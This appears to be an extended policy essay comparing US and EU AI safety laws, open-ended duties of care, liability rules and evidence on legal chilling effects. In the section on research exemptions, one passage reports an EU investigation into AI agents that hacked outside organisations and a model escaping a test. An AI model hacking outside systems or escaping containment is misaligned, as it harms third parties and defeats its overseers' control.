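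Anthropic's 2024 proposal for California combined self-written plans with shared liability for developers whose weak plans contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 includes no such liability, so a victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act still contain some open wording. Both treat a danger as catastrophic if there is a "foreseeable and material" risk that it will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. A company could be unsure whether some remote danger is foreseeable. But if it wrongly decides that the danger isn't, it has left something out of a document and faces a fine of a few million dollars at most. Under New York's original ban, the same mistake could have made the release itself illegal.

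The approach has spread. Illinois legislators have passed a similar bill, SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that most of them include the same four measures: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

### Clarity or lost substance?

Defenders of these changes can argue that developers now know more in advance about what the law requires. A developer can check whether its revenue exceeds $500 million and whether a report is late. A company that works in both California and New York can prepare largely the same documents for each. Smaller developers gain the most certainty because the heaviest duties don't apply to them, and New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research. Vague duties seemed most likely to discourage smaller developers and academic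 researchers.

Critics say lobbying weakened the laws. Either state's law would allow a developer to describe a serious risk in its framework, explain why it accepts that risk, and release the model. New York's original ban would at least have let a court consider whether the release was reasonable. The revenue threshold also excludes some companies that ought to worry people. A start-up that has spent a billion dollars on training and has very little revenue would have counted as a large developer under the original RAISE Act, but the amended act exempts it from the fullest duties.

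Hochul's complaint about specificity accounts for only part of what changed, because New York also removed or weakened provisions that were not vague. It dropped the annual audit and the rule against punishing employees who report dangers, and it lowered the $10 million fine. A wish to match California's SB 53 explains the loss of the audit, which SB 53 does not require, and perhaps the lower fines. It does not explain the loss of the whistleblower section, because SB 53 has one.

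A list of amendments doesn't show who asked for them, though, and some changes made the act stricter. New York added the 24-hour deadline, and it now requires large developers to name certain beneficial owners and pay a fee towards supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. Those rules could restore some of the substance the amendments removed, but they could also make the law less predictable.

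Advocacy groups have continued to press Congress for binding safety standards. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in asking that the government, "not AI companies", set them. The groups also asked for mandatory independent audits and argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. A government could meet these demands with detailed rules, so a group can reject frameworks that companies write for themselves without supporting an open-ended duty.

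### Open-ended duties in Congress

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026 as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the draft would give developers and the businesses that use their systems a duty of care "to prevent foreseeable harm", and move AI law towards product liability. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) describes a separate duty for online platforms to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

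Blackburn's duty is broader than SB 1047's because it isn't limited to catastrophes. Almost any harm from a general-purpose model is foreseeable to somebody, so the duty's scope would depend heavily on how courts limited "foreseeable." *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) argues that makers of aeroplanes and coffee pots owe such a duty and that "Big Tech" is the one exception. That argument has some force for social media companies, which Section 230 has protected, but it is weaker for AI developers, who already owe ordinary care under negligence law. The idea isn't new. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, would have made developers liable for harm and created a federal right to sue them.

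The Senate's main negotiations concerned a narrower duty with a much stronger regulator. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on 11 September that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, though its decisions could be challenged in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

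Three days later, Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test their products. Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

The Senate plan would change who decides what reasonable care means. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided, probably after an accident. Under the Senate plan, officials would examine a company's precautions while it could still improve them, so a developer could learn what the government expected without waiting for a lawsuit. This is close to the supervision that Schuett and colleagues want when the law relies on broad principles. But a secretary who can stop a release can also use an undefined word against a company the administration dislikes, and courts in vagueness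 cases worry about this kind of arbitrary enforcement. The right to go to federal court would help, but a judge would need some idea of what "reasonable" meant to overrule the secretary.

The talks did not produce a bill before the November election. Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that they were at a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to come in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. President Trump had suggested that he would not sign new AI rules anyway, saying that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools.

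House members have mostly worked on disclosure instead. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, follow them and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). This would bring back the audits that New York dropped. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft closely follows the state laws but raises the penalties to as much as $1 million a day. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, followed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose definitions include "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Unless someone defines "acceptable" with numbers or tests, it raises the same question as "reasonable".

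### How developers responded

Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups commented on the Senate text before its release. The clearest account of a developer's objections is in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays a Punchbowl News report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a nearly finished deal. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

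Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had given lawmakers its own draft, which would allow government action against advanced models only for imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics said this let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

These positions resemble those in Anthropic's July 2024 letter about SB 1047. In both years the company's reported objections were mainly to the government's powers rather than to the word "reasonable". That is some evidence that a large developer worries more about who can stop a release, and when, than about unclear wording. The two concerns overlap, because an undefined duty is much more alarming if an official can enforce it just before a launch.

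xAI's reaction to Colorado's law was more hostile, but it also objected to much more than vagueness. Like Anthropic's proposals, its lawsuit shows what a company wanted from lawmakers or a court. Neither Colorado's duty nor New York's was ever in force, so nobody could observe whether a developer would have withheld a model because of them.

### Liability after the harm

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presented the bill as a way to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. That would help people like the hospital patient described earlier, who never used the model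 or signed a contract with its developer. The bill also addresses the worry that developers could escape liability by blaming the actions of an autonomous system. On the same day Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) writes that the Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects conflicts over who should pay. If the administration relies on lawsuits instead of new rules, developers still face an open-ended duty wherever the claim is negligence.

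If Trahan's draft requires victims to show that the developer was careless, juries will have to decide how closely a reasonable company would have supervised its agents, with few earlier cases to guide them. If victims need to show only that the agent caused the harm, developers would be strictly liable, even if they had taken reasonable care.

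## What does "reasonably foreseeable misuse" ask of developers in Europe?

While American legislators removed open-ended duties, the European Union kept several in its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. Its strictest duties include planning for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". European officials have spent two years trying to make this and other vague phrases more specific, and in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties because that work was late.

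### Where the phrase applies

Article 3 of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as using a system "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose" when that use may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The developer, whom the Act calls the provider, sets the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Misuse therefore includes honest mistakes, such as a nurse using a diagnostic tool on children when its maker designed it for adults.

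The definition creates no duty by itself. It matters mainly because developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect people's jobs, schooling, credit or physical safety, must consider foreseeable misuse when they manage risks, write instructions and plan human oversight.

Under the risk management steps on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a developer must identify the risks of a system's intended use, then evaluate the risks of both that use and foreseeable misuse. But the step that requires safeguards refers only to the risks of the intended use. Read literally, these steps require the developer to study misuse but not to address dangers that arise only from misuse. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU courts also consider a law's purpose, and other articles require the developer to act. Its instructions must warn of foreseeable misuse that could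 cause harm, and it must design the system so that the people overseeing it can prevent or reduce that harm.

According to a recital, one of the non-binding explanations at the start of an EU law, developers should not have to give a system extra training specifically to address foreseeable misuse. Extra training is one of the main ways to make a language model refuse harmful requests, so this limits what developers could reasonably be expected to do.

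### A CV-screening tool

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and its instructions forbid using it to choose whom to dismiss. An employer that has to cut 40 of its 200 warehouse jobs uploads its workers' CVs and dismisses the 40 people with the lowest scores. Many are long-serving workers whose CVs are fifteen years old.

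The employer has broken the instructions, which the Act requires it to follow. But the maker could hardly argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, because it named that misuse in its own instructions.

It is harder to say what the maker should have done about it. Under the Act, developers must remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the remaining risks and give users the information they need. The maker could have required a vacancy number for every ranking or displayed a warning beside old CVs. But an employer could invent a vacancy, and an overworked manager would probably ignore the warning. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

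The same exclusion would have a very different effect for a general writing assistant. If the maker forbids customers to use the assistant for hiring, it is probably not high-risk, and the misuse duties don't apply to it. An employer who uses it to rank applicants anyway may take on the developer's duties. Under the July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a developer that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to give its documentation to whoever takes over those duties.

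This gives developers a reason to exclude high-risk uses on paper. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), officials would look at all of a developer's material, so a company that bans hiring uses in its terms but advertises to recruiters would gain little. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the draft also expects developers to document every intended and "reasonably foreseeable" use before deciding whether a system is high-risk. A company may therefore have to predict misuse before it knows whether it has a duty to plan for it.

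### A misuse duty already in force

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to systems of every risk level, and open-source systems are not exempt. Developers break it by offering a "nudification" app, but they can also break it by accident, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of their system and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that take foreseeable misuse into account. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a large company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

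This is probably the closest European equivalent to the duties that New York and Colorado dropped, and it is clearer in some respects. The amendment defines the harm in detail, including which body parts count and whether cartoons are covered. It also lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The safeguards must match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, but a regulator still has to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

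The ban doesn't hold a developer responsible for images that people can make only after "significant technical modification" of its system, but the text doesn't define "significant." As the debate over SB 1047 showed, someone who downloads a model's weights can sometimes remove its safeguards in under an hour for a few dollars. A regulator might call that modification significant because it requires technical skill, or insignificant because it is so cheap. The amendment partly allows for this, since the corrections expected of a developer after misuse can depend on how it released the system, including as open source.

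### What late standards meant for companies

The EU expected private technical bodies to supply much of the detail. At the Commission's request, European standardisation organisations write harmonised standards, and regulators presume that a developer who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. A standard can specify which tests the maker of the CV tool should run and what records to keep, though the maker will still have to make some judgments.

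The standards were late, and so were the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk. datalawgy (2026), in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, notes that the guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, and the Commission was still consulting on a draft in June. The duties were to apply from 2 August, but the EU published their postponement on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July.

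| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, such as the ban on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
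| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

In early 2026, the maker of a CV tool had to either build a compliance system from the Act's general wording, and perhaps redo it once the standards came out, or wait for the standards and risk breaking the law in August. The European Union acknowledged in its amendment that the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. But the postponement mostly rewarded companies that had waited, and they now have less reason to take the 2027 deadline seriously. The new dates are fixed, though, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

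The amendment also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A company could launch its CV tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years by leaving it largely unchanged. If it wanted to rebuild the tool to reduce bias, it would have to decide whether the change was "significant", and a cautious company might decide against rebuilding it.

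Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the standards are being developed. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations drafting them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A company that helps draft a standard learns early what compliance will require and can push for its own methods, while a small company that doesn't take part finds out later.

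### The code of practice and Meta's refusal

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act. All must document their models and respect copyright, though the rules are lighter for open-source releases. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice on how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

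OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go far beyond the AI Act.

Only the first of Kaplan's objections is about vagueness. Meta could still object that a perfectly clear code demanded too much. The complaint about uncertainty also seems odd at first, because the code is much more detailed than the Act, whose duties still apply to Meta. Having refused to sign the code, Meta has to show in some other way that it meets them.

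Still, signing the code doesn't give developers full certainty. They may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but under the July 2026 amendment this doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. The code's wording also needs interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets one commitment, which requires developers to say who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each major risk. It draws on the commitment's wording, related law and practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. Such guidance can gradually make a duty clearer, but explaining this one commitment took over a year.

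Gonzalez Torres studied the drafting and found that large developers were often comfortable with uncertainty, while smaller ones wanted clear rules. Meta said it was an exception.

### Does publishing a model count as research?

The Act contains exemptions meant to protect science. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Another covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. A doctoral student who trains a model to grade essays and studies its errors in her laboratory should be exempt under either.

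Researchers at many conferences normally publish their code and model with the paper so that others can check the results. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that this could void the Act's research exemptions. One exemption mentions only systems "put into service", which means supplied directly to a user or used by the developer. A public upload looks more like placing a system on the market, which that exemption doesn't mention. The other exemption ends once a system is on the market. The Act also counts free supply, so charging nothing wouldn't help.

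The open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk or prohibited systems. An essay-grading system used in schools is high-risk, so on this reading the student might have to provide risk management, documentation and monitoring for as long as people used it. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million. Wernick and Meding add that the International Conference on Machine Learning, where their paper appeared, requires authors to comply with the Act, so an author could get into trouble with a conference long before a regulator noticed her work.

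The strongest reply is that a system reaches the market only through "commercial activity". Under the Commission's general guide to product law, whether supply is commercial depends on the case, including how regularly someone supplies goods and why, and occasional supply by charities and hobbyists usually doesn't count. A university group that posts one model with one paper has a good claim to the same treatment. Wernick and Meding answer that "commercial" has to be read broadly, because a narrow reading would let public bodies escape a law that covers policing, welfare and schools. But a public body that builds a system for its own use has "put it into service", and the definition of that term doesn't mention commercial activity. Even on a narrow reading, the law would therefore still cover a police force that builds its own facial recognition system.

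Their argument is stronger for researchers at companies and at universities with corporate partners. Google's researchers publish papers much as academics do, but it is hard to call anything Google releases non-commercial. A university group that trains a model with a company's money might not know whether uploading it counts as non-commercial.

Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could publish only the trained model rather than a working system, because the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems. A demonstration on a website counts as a system, while a file of weights may not. This favours the less safe option, because a researcher can take down a demonstration but can't recall weights. Wernick and Meding also suggest labelling a release as research-only, but a general-purpose model with that restriction would lose the exemptions the Act gives open-source releases.

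Most academic models probably face little risk. Few have a high-risk purpose, and most university projects use fewer than the about 10²³ training operations that the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Wernick and Meding accept that regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations, but expect harm from university lawyers, who will "err on the side of caution", as in the theoretical example of the university that withholds a free model. They guess, partly by analogy with European privacy law, that the chance the Act will influence research is above 50%. They do not name a model that anyone withheld.

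Industry also wants to know how far the AI Act's research exemptions reach. The drug industry's European federation maintains that AI used solely for developing medicines is exempt, according to Pinsent Masons. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as giving no special exemption to systems that use biometric signals to monitor people in a study. The Commission promised in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* to prioritize guidance on the research exemptions, especially for medicines and medical devices. That guidance may not help computer scientists preparing conference papers. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines research in its binding provisions, so the term itself is also unsettled. The Commission has proposed a definition for privacy law that might later be used in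 other laws.

The exemption for testing can also favour the largest developers. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test before anyone has sold it. If the exemption applies, its vague wording will have protected two of the world's richest AI companies from a law aimed largely at them, while the student with the essay grader will still not know how the law applies to her.

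### Liability for defective software

A separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, lets people injured by defective products claim compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. Liability is strict, so victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

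A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and a recital extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by a distracted machine operator or a child. A developer can't make an unsafe product safe just by listing its dangers. A warning that fulfils part of the AI Act's misuse duty might therefore do little to protect the developer in a liability case.

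Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, but it still has to decide how much safety people can expect from a chatbot. The developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is much narrower than showing that the developer acted reasonably, and member states may limit it.

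Victims also get help proving their claims. If a claimant shows that her case is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. In very complex cases, a court can also presume a defect or its link to the harm if the claimant shows that it is likely to exist. A developer's internal test results could decide such a case.

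The directive is clearer than the AI Act about open-source software. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and its recitals state that posting such software in an open repository doesn't by itself put it on the market. Wernick and Meding want the same rule in the AI Act. If a company builds the software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the software, not the volunteer who wrote it. The boundary is less clear for a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services.

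The directive would not help the warehouse workers who lost their jobs because of the CV tool. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for discrimination or lost wages alone. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims like theirs, partly by letting courts presume that a developer's or user's fault had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The workers would have to rely on their own country's employment, discrimination and negligence law.

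## Have unclear laws chilled useful work in other fields?

Critics of AI safety duties have mostly predicted a chilling effect, because there is little data so far to measure one. Other fields have longer records. Raw-material suppliers, doctors and website owners have all faced legal risks they could not easily judge, and researchers have tried to measure how much useful work those groups gave up.

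### Measuring work that nobody did

Projects abandoned out of caution leave almost no trace, so researchers have to estimate what people would have done under a different law. Schauer conceded in 1978 that his theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Courts face a dilemma as a result, according to the privacy scholar Daniel Solove. If judges believe everyone who claims to have been chilled, anybody can establish a chill, but if they demand proof, even honest people will often have none.

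In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) surveyed 1,212 internet users about several hypothetical legal threats. Of those who read about a vague law that made it a crime to harass or intimidate people online, 39% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics, while 47% said it would make no difference. When asked to imagine receiving a legal notice about something they had posted, 75% said they would be less likely to speak.

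These answers suggest that an unclear law frightens people much less than a letter addressed to them. But Penney did not test a clear version of the same law, so the 39% reflects reactions to the whole law, including its criminal penalty, and not just its vagueness. Only 34% said they would challenge a notice they believed was mistaken, and 81% of the rest gave the expense as a reason.

Answers like these are weak evidence of how people behave. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) cites research showing that people who say they worry about privacy tend to exaggerate their concern and often act as if they had none. A company that opposes a bill has a further reason to exaggerate, which is one problem with using the letters about SB 1047 as evidence.

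Court records can't show how much useful work unclear laws have chilled. Townend's *Online chilling effects in England and Wales* (2014) draws on two surveys of online journalists, who reported that most of their encounters with defamation and privacy law happened outside court. Court records also miss security researchers who decide not to publish a finding after receiving a lawyer's letter.

A better method is to count what people did before and after a legal shock. In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden showing that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. Penney counted the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. The average fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards. Reading an encyclopedia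 is lawful, so the drop looks more like a chilling effect than deterrence of unlawful conduct.

But whether the chill looked like a one-off drop or a lasting decline depended on one of the 48 articles, which was about Hamas and drew far more readers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With that article included, total views dropped sharply after the revelations but then went on rising. Without it, views grew by about 30,000 a month before June 2013 and shrank by about 33,000 a month afterwards.

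A before-and-after count also can't rule out another cause at the same time, such as a general decline in Wikipedia use. The usual remedy is to compare the results with those of a similar group that the shock should not have affected. Penney used Wikipedia articles about security agencies, which probably attract similar readers but give them less to worry about. This comparison was imperfect because news of the surveillance reached everybody. The method works best when a legal change strongly affects one group and largely spares a similar one, as happened with American makers of medical implants in 1990.

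### Five cents' worth of polymer

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of jaw implants, which it produced with a polymer from DuPont. Surgeons liked the implants at first, then found that they were breaking apart and patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which could still pay. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or over $60,000 per lawsuit.

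The law had been largely on DuPont's side. Courts don't usually hold the maker of a sound raw material liable for what a buyer does with it, and DuPont had told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgment. But it still had to defend hundreds of cases, any of which a jury might have decided against it. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits around the same time.

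DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers gave up very little by refusing, since by one estimate the polymer they sold for implants was worth 0.005% of what they earned from other industries.

Galasso and Luo studied how this affected implants that had nothing wrong with them, such as pacemakers and artificial hips, whose makers had relied on the same suppliers. They used 46,645 US medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995, which the patent office had sorted into narrow technical categories. They counted a category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants, and compared these with the other categories. They left out jaw and breast implants because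 inventors in those fields had more direct reasons to pull back.

Before 1990, the gap in patenting between the two groups was stable. Galasso and Luo estimate that from 1990 onwards the average implant category produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected from the comparison group, a fall of 36%. The shortfall began in 1990 and was about four times as large by 1995, as more suppliers left.

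American companies' implant patents fell significantly compared with those of foreign companies, which sold to the same American patients under the same liability law but could more easily buy polymer from suppliers outside the United States. The number of implant operations didn't fall detectably. These findings make it less likely that the decline in patents happened because patients had lost faith in implants or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. Applications to market new high-risk implants fell by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate, although this estimate is less precise than the one for patents.

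Polymer patents did not fall significantly, either overall or at DuPont. Nearly all of DuPont's polymer customers made something other than implants, so it had as much reason as ever to invent new materials. A study of only DuPont, the company in court, would have found no chilling effect. The published article, Galasso and Luo (2022), also reports a large effect on implants and no significant effect on polymers.

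In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier raises its price by half of the liability it expects from each sale and absorbs the rest. Once that liability is greater than the most any customer would pay, no price makes the sale worthwhile and the supplier leaves the market. This is the same as the worked example of the free model, with the addition that when the supplier leaves to protect itself, the loss falls on companies that nobody has sued.

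Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which shields suppliers of raw materials unless they helped design or make the implant, or the material itself was defective. By 2016 suppliers had relied on the act in five cases and won them all. Implant patenting caught up with patenting of other devices four or five years after the act passed. It didn't then pull ahead, which suggests the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. The act may not explain the whole recovery, because implant makers had also looked for substitute materials and offered suppliers better insurance.

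Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. This estimate is rough and doesn't fully account for the injuries that some of those devices might have caused. The case is also extreme. Two earlier large studies found that, on average, more liability was associated with more research or more patents, and Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits against device makers reduced new products only in the categories under litigation.

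The implant case is mainly evidence about how the size of a liability, compared with the profit at stake, affects suppliers. Suppliers were uncertain about how many people would sue and what juries would do, and a better-worded duty of care would not have removed that uncertainty. An exemption that let them get out of a lawsuit early did help.

A developer that gives away a model's weights is in a similar position to DuPont. It supplies a general-purpose material to strangers, earns little or nothing from each use, and often has more money than the companies that build on its work. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same pattern could appear, because many innovators there are start-ups that would go bankrupt before they could compensate the people they harmed.

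DuPont could refuse implant makers and carry on selling to everyone else, but a developer that publishes weights can't choose who downloads them, so it has to release the model to everybody or to nobody. That makes the AI case worse. On the other hand, implant makers needed a steady supply of polymer, while companies that build on open models could keep using the ones they had already downloaded if developers stopped publishing weights. They would lose the next generation of models.

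### Doctors who order one more test

Doctors who fear lawsuits can't drop a whole class of patients as easily as DuPont dropped a class of customers, so they are more likely to keep treating them and order an extra scan. Researchers call this defensive medicine, meaning tests and procedures that doctors order only to reduce the threat of a lawsuit. It is closer to the conformity Penney describes than to silence.

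Between 60% and 90% of US doctors say they practise defensive medicine, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Why Do So Many Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*. In a survey of British hospital doctors, 78% said the same. Fear of damages doesn't easily explain the British figure, because the National Health Service pays when a patient wins a negligence claim against one of its hospitals. The doctors may be more afraid of complaints and disciplinary hearings, or they may use "defensive" as a convenient label for any test of doubtful value.

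Changes in state law provide better evidence. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, when many states were limiting malpractice claims. Where the reforms directly reduced doctors' liability, for example by capping damages, spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%. Deaths and complications did not change substantially, so doctors had probably been providing much of the extra care to protect themselves. Kessler and McClellan later found that a 10% rise in expected malpractice payments was associated with up to 3.9% more hospital spending on heart attack patients.

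Soldiers on active duty in the US military could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, while their families could. In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference, along with the closure of some base hospitals, to estimate the effect of immunity from lawsuits. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduces hospital spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

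All these comparisons involve differences in how much a doctor stands to lose, or in whether a patient can sue at all. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina instead changed the standard of care. From the mid-2000s, patients suing over emergency treatment there generally had to prove gross negligence rather than ordinary carelessness. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman et al., 2014) compared emergency visits in the three states with visits in neighbouring states. Doctors ordered as many scans and admitted as many patients as before. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia and did not fall in the other two states.

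The doctors may not have known about the change, or they may dislike lawsuits so much that they want to avoid even those they would win. Either explanation suggests that redrafting a duty may not change behaviour quickly. But this isn't a direct test of vagueness, because gross negligence is a more lenient standard than ordinary negligence, not a clearer one.

There is less evidence that liability makes doctors stop practicing altogether. *Defensive Medicine and Disappearing Doctors?* (Baicker and Chandra, 2005) compared malpractice payments between states and over time and found little effect on the total number of doctors, although rural areas may have lost some.

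Extra caution may well protect doctors from malpractice claims. The USC Schaeffer Center reports that doctors who spent more in one year were substantially less likely to face a claim the next. That fits Calfee and Craswell's point that people take extra care partly to avoid blame. The finding doesn't prove that the spending prevented the claims, because thorough doctors may order more tests and also make fewer mistakes.

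Doctors have long worked under a vague duty of reasonable care, with large damages for breaching it. They seldom stop work because of it, but they take modest extra precautions that do their patients little good. An AI developer deciding how much to test is in a similar position, except that it pays for its own tests and they delay its product. The patient or an insurer usually pays for a doctor's extra scan, which may earn the doctor or hospital a fee. Developers should therefore be less inclined than doctors to test too much. Their extra tests may also be more useful, because the risks of a new model are less well known than the effects of heart treatments.

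### Websites that closed before anyone tested the law

In 2018 Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which made it a crime to run a website "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. FOSTA also removed part of platforms' Section 230 protection from liability for their users' conduct, making it easier for states to prosecute them and for trafficking victims to sue them.

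Critics asked what "facilitate" covered. A forum where sex workers warn one another about violent clients makes prostitution safer, and in that sense easier.

Craigslist and Reddit removed content before they knew how the law would be applied. Within two days of the Senate passing the bill in March 2018, Craigslist had taken down its American personal ads, including those of people looking for a date or a friend. It said that "any tool or service can be misused" and that it could not put its other services at risk. Reddit banned several forums about escorts in the same week. President Trump signed the bill on 11 April.

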